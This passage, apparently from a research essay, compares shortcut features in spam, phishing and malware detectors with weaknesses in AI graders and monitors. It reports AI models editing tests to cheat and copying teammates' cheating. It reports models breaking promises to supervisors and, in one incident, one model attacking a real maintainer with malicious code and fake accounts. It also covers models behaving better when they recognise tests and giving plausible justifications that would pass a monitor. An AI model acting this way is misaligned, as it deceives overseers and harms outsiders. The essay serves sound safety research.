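| Add a well-known website's address | 0.7 | 1 |
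| Redesign the app to work without text messages | 2.0 | 12 |

The fastest evasion takes one hour and uses only the store's address. If the detector's developers remove that feature, evasion still takes only two hours, because the attacker can combine the library names with the screen names to lower the score by 1.7. If they remove the library names as well, the attacker can use the screen names and the website's address to lower it by 1.5, also in two hours. The time rises to 12 hours only when the developers remove the screen names too.

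The example keeps the other weights fixed. In practice, retraining would change them and might give more weight to the remaining features that attackers can easily manipulate.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, found the same effect on a benchmark of 11,055 websites with 30 features. A feature could be suspicious, neutral or legitimate-looking. The researchers scored each one-step change as 1 for features a phisher can change within a day, such as links and certificates, and 4 for features such as a domain's age. For 300 phishing sites that all four of their models had caught, they calculated the exact minimum total score needed to evade each model. The median was 2 for every model, equivalent to changing one of the easier features from suspicious to legitimate-looking.

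They then cut the detector down to eight features, most of them hard to change. One of the eight, the site's security certificate, was still easy to change, and the median stayed at 2. Making the certificate harder to change raised the median to 3 with eight features but had no effect with all 30, because other easy changes were available.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how hard the features are to change, not on how complex the model is. This mostly holds for the median, but the choice of model made some difference. When the models used eight features and the phisher could not fully improve the hardest ones, three tree-based models still caught 17% to 19% of the sites whatever the phisher did within the budget, while logistic regression caught none. The benchmark is old, and the researchers themselves decided how hard each change was. Their simulated phisher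 could only remove suspicious signs, so one who also added harmless content might have evaded detection more easily.

Using fewer features can make a detector easier to evade. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik note that attackers can often swap one feature for an equivalent, such as "cash" for "money". If developers keep only the most predictive words, the attacker has fewer words to replace. In their tests on email, the best number of features tended to be higher when an attacker was present. They suggest merging interchangeable words into a single feature, so that swapping them does not change the detector's result. Developers who prune a detector should therefore consider how easily an attacker can change each feature, as well as how well it predicts.

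### How many queries a cheap evasion takes

Attackers who don't know a detector's weights have to find an easy change by testing the detector. In *Adversarial Learning*, a companion to their study of good words, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many tests, or queries, attackers need. They considered an attack efficient if the number of queries grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of features.

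How easily an attacker can find a low-effort way to evade a detector that adds up weighted features depends on the kind of feature. If features can take any numerical value, the evasion that takes the least effort changes only the feature that affects the score most per unit of effort. An attacker can estimate the weights efficiently and get as close to the minimum effort as desired.

If features are only present or absent, like words in an email, finding out whether a particular word matters at all can be extremely hard. Yet an attacker who pays the same for every change can still efficiently find an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum. The procedure starts from a legitimate message that passes and works towards the spam message the attacker wants to send:

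1. List every word in which the two messages differ.
2. Undo each difference in turn, and keep the result if the message still passes.
3. Try replacing two of the remaining differences with a single new one.
4. Repeat until nothing helps.

On the filters trained on Hotmail users' messages, the attack did much better than this guarantee. In the median case, its cost was 14% above the minimum for naive Bayes and 17% above it for maximum entropy.

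| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes: words changed / queries | Maximum entropy: words changed / queries |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 / 261,000 | 10 / 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 34 / 25,000 | 12 / 10,000 |

With the shorter list, an attacker changed two more words to get past the maximum entropy filter but used over 100,000 fewer queries. These figures are medians and leave out the runs in which the attack couldn't get started, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. In those runs, swapping words in the message body found no single word that changed the filter's decision.

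In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the theory to detectors for which either the malicious or the harmless inputs form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour are one example. They proved that an attacker can efficiently find an evasion that changes the original attack almost as little as possible, without reconstructing the detector's boundary, which can be far harder. Keeping a model secret therefore offers limited protection if attackers can test it freely.

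Both papers assume that the detector doesn't change during the attack and that the attacker can test any combination of features. An operator can undermine these assumptions by retraining the detector, limiting accounts or delaying responses. But query limits help less when many evasions need only a small budget. In Allagan and colleagues' test with all 30 features, limiting the attacker to 50 queries raised the share of sites that survived a budget of 2 by at most eight percentage points. An operator can't impose query limits on a filter like Chrome's.

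### Benchmarks, products and engineered exceptions

A shortcut that exists only in a benchmark mainly misleads researchers and their readers. The TTL values in the DARPA data can't help an intruder unless someone installs a detector trained on that data. A shortcut in a product can let attacks through even if the product otherwise works well, as happened with Cylance's antivirus.

Evidence from one setting therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other. Biggio (2024) argues in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* that developers can't tell from existing data how well a system will withstand evasion, so they have to simulate attacks against it. For most of the products in this history, only outsiders have published such tests.

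Products also contain hand-written rules. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial malware detectors typically check signatures and lists of trusted files first, then apply a model that reads the file, and finally run the remaining suspicious files in a sandbox. Vendors keep the details secret, so this description is partly inferred from public documents.

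An engineered exception can be safer than a learned one. If a trusted-file list identifies files by hash, a file no longer matches after a single byte is added, so an attacker can't extend the exception to malware. Cylance's exceptions were looser, but still looked much harder to exploit than the network's learned association between game text and safe files. Engineers can also delete a bad exception without retraining the model.

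However, hand-written rules can make a learned shortcut more damaging. In the design that Ponte and colleagues tested, a file that the static model scores as clearly harmless never reaches the sandbox. This saves computing time, but an attacker who fools the static model also avoids the more thorough check. Ponte and colleagues found that such filtering widened the system's attack surface, and Chrome's phishing filter had the same weakness.

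### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Hoffman (2021) argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* that making a security model harder to deceive tends to make it less accurate, because spurious associations often help prediction. Defenders therefore have to choose between threats, since a detector that resists disguised malware may miss more ordinary malware.

Researchers dispute whether the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that it exists in a simple artificial setting, where one feature is usually right and hard to change, while many others are each only weakly informative. Together the weak features allow nearly perfect predictions, but an attacker who shifts each one slightly can reverse the prediction they jointly support. A classifier that ignores them is safer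 but makes more errors when nobody attacks.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) replies that real data need not look like this. In four image collections, apart from a few duplicates and noisy examples, pictures of different classes were at least three times as far apart as the largest change attackers in such studies may make. If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate, and no change smaller than r can fool it. The paper therefore attributes the trade-off to current training methods. Its proof shows that a good classifier exists for such data but does not show how to train one.

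In practice, training image models to resist attack still makes them substantially less accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary models, matching 184 of them to the same or a related design. The attack-resistant models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and type of attack.

Both sides' arguments concern small changes to an input, so neither fully applies to security. A malware author can add megabytes of harmless content to a file because nobody looks at it. A detector's robustness depends on whether the attacker can give a malicious file the same feature values as a harmless one. If so, no classifier that uses only those features can separate the two. If some features are hard to manipulate, a robust and accurate detector may be possible.

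Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) tested this on Windows malware in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They compared EMBER's features with 40 that they chose because attackers would find them hard to change. Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one. Resistance is the share of detected malware that still triggered the detector after eight automated attacks.

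| Random forest | AUC | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER features | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| EMBER features, with altered malware added to training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| EMBER features, fragile ones removed | 95.2% | 100% |
| 40 hard-to-change features | 94.6% | 98.5% |

Training on altered malware improved resistance without lowering accuracy, which suggests that gaining resistance does not always require losing accuracy. But the training examples apparently came from the same toolkit as the attacks, and each attack was limited to 60 seconds. Guaranteeing that added content could never lower the score, however, reduced the AUC of another model using the 40 features from 92.3% to 76.2%.

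The security cases fall between these extremes. The segmented spam filter lost little recall, while the two Android defences lost much more. In Allagan and colleagues' study, cutting the features to eight lowered accuracy by five to six points without making the median evasion any harder. Developers can evidently lose accuracy and gain little in return if they leave attackers one easy change.

Some of the accuracy lost by removing a shortcut may have existed only on the benchmark, just as part of DREBIN's higher recall reflected the difference between app markets. Removing a feature makes a detector less accurate in use only if that feature helps it detect real, unaltered attacks.

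### Which repairs lasted

Retraining quickly made spam filters effective again, but only until spammers changed their words. Li and Vorobeychik call repeated retraining a weak solution because attackers adapt fast and labelling new examples is expensive. Large mail providers have an advantage over most because their users supply labels every day.

Defences designed for known attacks have a poor record more generally. Hoffman cites a 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 defences presented at leading machine-learning conferences, even though the designers had tested each one against attacks. Google left the older part of Chrome's phishing filter open to the 2016 method for at least seven years. It is not known whether Cylance's quick patch lasted.

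Sender reputation has the best record among these repairs. Google described it in 2007 and still used it in 2018, despite spammers' workarounds. It lasted because it made evasion harder, and because Google kept updating the scores and combined them with other checks.

Repairs to datasets have worked only where researchers adopted them. Some researchers still train on the uncorrected CIC-IDS2017, and newer benchmarks have repeated some of the old faults.

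## AI models that monitor other AI models

Developers use AI models to supervise other AI models, partly because people can't read everything the models produce. A supervising model may grade another model's work during training or monitor its behaviour afterwards. Like a spam filter, it has to tell good from bad using the evidence it receives, and it may rely on a shortcut to do so. The supervised model can learn to exploit that shortcut without anyone searching for it, because training favours any behaviour that scores highly.

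### Grading in training and watching in use

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code or a language model that reads an answer.

An AI monitor watches a model in use and flags misconduct. Its verdicts change the model only if developers use them in later training or to decide which version to release. A monitor may therefore be under very little optimization pressure, unlike a training grader, whose scores continually shape the model it grades.

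Anthropic used a model as a monitor in 2026, after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan searched transcripts of the models' work for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

Finding the four known cases is a useful check but weak evidence about recall. If the cases were independent, a monitor that caught only 80% of such incidents would still catch all four about 41% of the time. Claude also couldn't catch anything the first scan had missed, a weakness that Chrome's phishing filter shared.

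### Where a shortcut could enter

Confirmed cases of misconduct by AI models are rare, so a developer who wants examples for a monitor will often have to stage them, for instance by telling a model to sabotage a task. Harmless examples can come from ordinary use. The two groups will then differ in ways unrelated to misconduct. For example, staged transcripts may be shorter or involve a company that doesn't exist. A monitor could learn to recognise those differences, much as DREBIN learned to recognise app markets, and still do well on staged examples held back for testing.

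Developers can avoid this training by giving a general-purpose language model written instructions, but they will probably still use staged examples to choose the instructions and the alarm threshold. Such a monitor may also have the biases of LLM judges, which accepted more incorrect programs when a comment called them correct.

A grader can also have incomplete tests, a flaw that involves no statistical association. If the tests cover only a few cases, code that handles just those cases gets full marks. This affects training the same way a learned shortcut does, because the model can earn the score without doing the task.

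### Training pressure in place of an attacker

A simplified calculation shows how training can exploit a flaw that nobody has noticed. Suppose a share q of a model's attempts contain some behaviour, and that each round of training multiplies the frequency of an attempt by its score. If attempts with the behaviour score a on average and the others score b, the new share is

q′ = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

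In an invented example, 1% of attempts falsely state that all tests passed, and the grader accepts 60% of these and 50% of the others. The odds of the false statement grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so it appears in about half of attempts after 25 rounds and in 99% after 50. Real training algorithms differ in detail, but they also strengthen whatever accompanies a higher score.

The calculation is a special case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

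change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is a trait, w is reproductive success (in this case the score), and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to language models and illustrates it with a toy simulation. Reward in the simulation depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, training couldn't spread it.

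The reward in that simulation was sound, so a useless trait can spread even when the grader makes no mistakes. A flawed grader also rewards the trait directly.

Training also searches more thoroughly than spammers could. Finding the best words against Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter took about 62,000 test messages. A training run with, for example, 10,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each would produce 640,000 scores. The training algorithm also receives each score, while a spammer learned only whether a message had arrived.

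A model might learn a separate trick for each task, or one general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes the general strategy more likely. Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds, split evenly among the kinds of task it covers. Training can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind in 100 rounds if there are ten kinds, but in only one round if there are 1,000. It can reinforce the general strategy in all 1,000 rounds in both cases.

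Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, also predict that variety favours such general strategies when computation is fixed. This is awkward for developers, who usually fix shortcuts by adding more varied data. Variety should still weaken tricks that work in only one setting.

### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for the general strategy in a real training run. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader prefers. The grader can be a training reward, a test or a deployed monitor. They compare a reward-seeking model to the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals, because both can give the right output for the wrong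 reason.

A reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To separate them, the researchers gave models false beliefs under which the two conflicted:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite.
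2. They made a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only preferences and never showed a model acting on them.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

For a style f, the measure is

gap = P(model uses f | grader wants f, users don't) − P(model uses f | users want f, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. For their main comparison, the researchers converted these probabilities to log-odds so that styles that were already very common or very rare would not distort the results.

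The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability without safety training. They tested three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between the other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

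A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Belief given to the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
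| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion didn't make the model less honest. Believing the opposite made it much more honest, which suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected would earn a high score. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

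The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems, a form of reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). For one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

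This is the best evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from a single run of an old model. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't measure. The researchers examined other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

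### Cheating that spreads without further training

Models can also respond to a flawed grader that they have only read about. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Writing code to pass the faulty test broke the rules.

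Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. A further experiment showed that the cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which promised that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, with no new training, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

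Agents also copied each other's cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing the grader accept a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Having the grader reject the teammate's cheat did little to prevent copying, so wanting a high score can't fully explain it. The agents may also have taken a teammate's work as a sign of what was normal.

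This makes a miss more serious for a monitor than for a spam filter, where letting one message through is usually a single mistake. A monitor that lets one agent cheat may soon face many that do.

### Models that recognise a test

Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's alignment blog reports that this has already affected the results of behavioural tests. Intrusion detectors similarly recognised the DARPA test network, but here the monitored model, rather than the detector, recognises the test. Malware that stops early in a sandbox is a closer parallel, although a model may behave well in a test without planning to misbehave elsewhere.

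The most detailed evidence came after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but caused no harm.

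*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity challenge with a permitted target and described earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead, and the reason it usually gave when it didn't.

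| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
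| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5's stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, so it might do worse in a setting with fewer of them. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also wrote far more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to alignment.

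The size of the drop allows a rough check. If a model recognises a share r of tests, misbehaves at rate m in the tests it doesn't recognise, and never misbehaves in those it does, then

measured rate = (1 − r) × m

If Opus 5 were no better aligned than Mythos 5, m would still be about 60%, and Opus 5 would have to recognise more than 98% of the tests to reach a measured rate of 1%. That is possible, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, but a mixture of awareness and real improvement seems a more likely explanation.

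In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. If so, the 32% figure overstates what it would do on the real internet. But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one, and Mythos 5 had described a real maintainer as simulated.

### Explanations that mislead a monitor

Mythos 5's mistake about the maintainer also matters for monitors that read a model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that would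 allow the attack to continue.

A monitor that accepts such arguments will classify the activity as a harmless exercise. The researchers cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, which found that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning offered a justification for its actions. Here, a plausible explanation acts as a shortcut feature, much like the false comment in FRUITSHELL. But nothing in the analysis suggests that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning to deceive a monitor.

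Asking the model directly is not a reliable check either. The researchers recreated the original incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16, Mythos 5 generally answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

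### How far the comparison with spam and malware goes

AI developers have advantages that spam filter operators lacked. They control the training of the model they supervise, so they can replace a bad grader and restart training from an earlier checkpoint. They also control what the model can access. UK AISI responded to its incident partly by making its test environments more secure, which limits the damage a model can do if it behaves badly.

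Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the model wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This experiment provides stronger evidence than the model's explanations do, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

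The supervised model is also not necessarily hostile. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. In other UK AISI tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage attempts 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. UK AISI urges caution about these low rates because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

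Still, a model can exploit a grader without being hostile. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of its cybersecurity skills tests. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's faulty reasoning was probably aimed at completing its task, though they call their evidence about the cause indirect.

Developers' control over a model's training can also make the problem worse. When a spam filter learned to catch one trick, spammers had to find another, and users' complaints revealed the filter's errors. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that correctly predicts its grader gets full marks, so training does not penalise it. Training against the misconduct a grader catches might then teach the model more about the grader and little about what its developers want.

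Unlike a spammer and a spam filter, a monitor and the model it watches may come from the same company and have learned from much of the same text. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulated scenarios and classify the results, and Opus 5 was also one of the eight models they tested. Any misconduct it failed to recognise could have gone uncounted in its own transcripts and in those of similar models, though this overlap doesn't show that it favoured itself.

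The comparison with security detectors is therefore strongest for a fixed grader that developers train a model against for a long time. It is weaker for a monitor whose verdicts are not used in training, especially if people investigate its alarms and the monitored model can do little damage in the meantime.

### Five predictions

The security record and the newer studies support several predictions. Each percentage is a judgement, not a calculation, of how likely a prediction is to hold.

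1. Most monitors developed mainly on staged misconduct will catch at least ten percentage points less real misconduct than their staged tests suggest, at the same rate of false alarms (85%). Malware detectors trained in a sandbox caught far less on real machines, and intrusion detectors also did much worse outside their test networks. Tests of several monitors on independently confirmed incidents would refute this if most of the gaps were smaller than ten points.

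2. When developers train a model for a long time against a grader that never changes, the grader's scores will eventually rise faster than the quality that independent experts find in the same work (80%). The grounds are the growing attention to the grader during o3's training and the ease with which attackers outran fixed spam filters. Long training runs in which both measures kept rising together would count against it.

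3. Models that often mention being tested will misbehave more in equally difficult situations that they don't recognise as tests (70%). Malware that checks for a sandbox sets the precedent, and OpenAI and UK AISI both treat awareness as a factor in their results. To refute the prediction, researchers would have to make tests much harder to recognise, confirm that recognition had fallen, and find no increase in misconduct.

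4. A second monitor from the same model family will catch fewer of the first monitor's misses than an equally accurate monitor of a different kind (75%). Precise changes that fooled Chrome's phishing filter did not fool an unrelated detector. Epoch AI's work suggests that a model can overlook the same flaws when it grades a report as when it writes one. Equal catch rates in a direct comparison would show that family matters less than this.

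5. Over the next two years, most publicly documented failures of monitors will involve unfamiliar situations or plausible explanations, with no sign that the supervised model tailored its behaviour to the monitor (65%). Phishers mostly used crude tricks, and intrusion detectors failed on realistic traffic when nobody was trying to evade them. Investigators may overlook subtle evasion, which would make this prediction look better than it is. It would fail if most documented cases contained evidence, in the model's reasoning or internal activity, that it had changed its behaviour to avoid an alarm.
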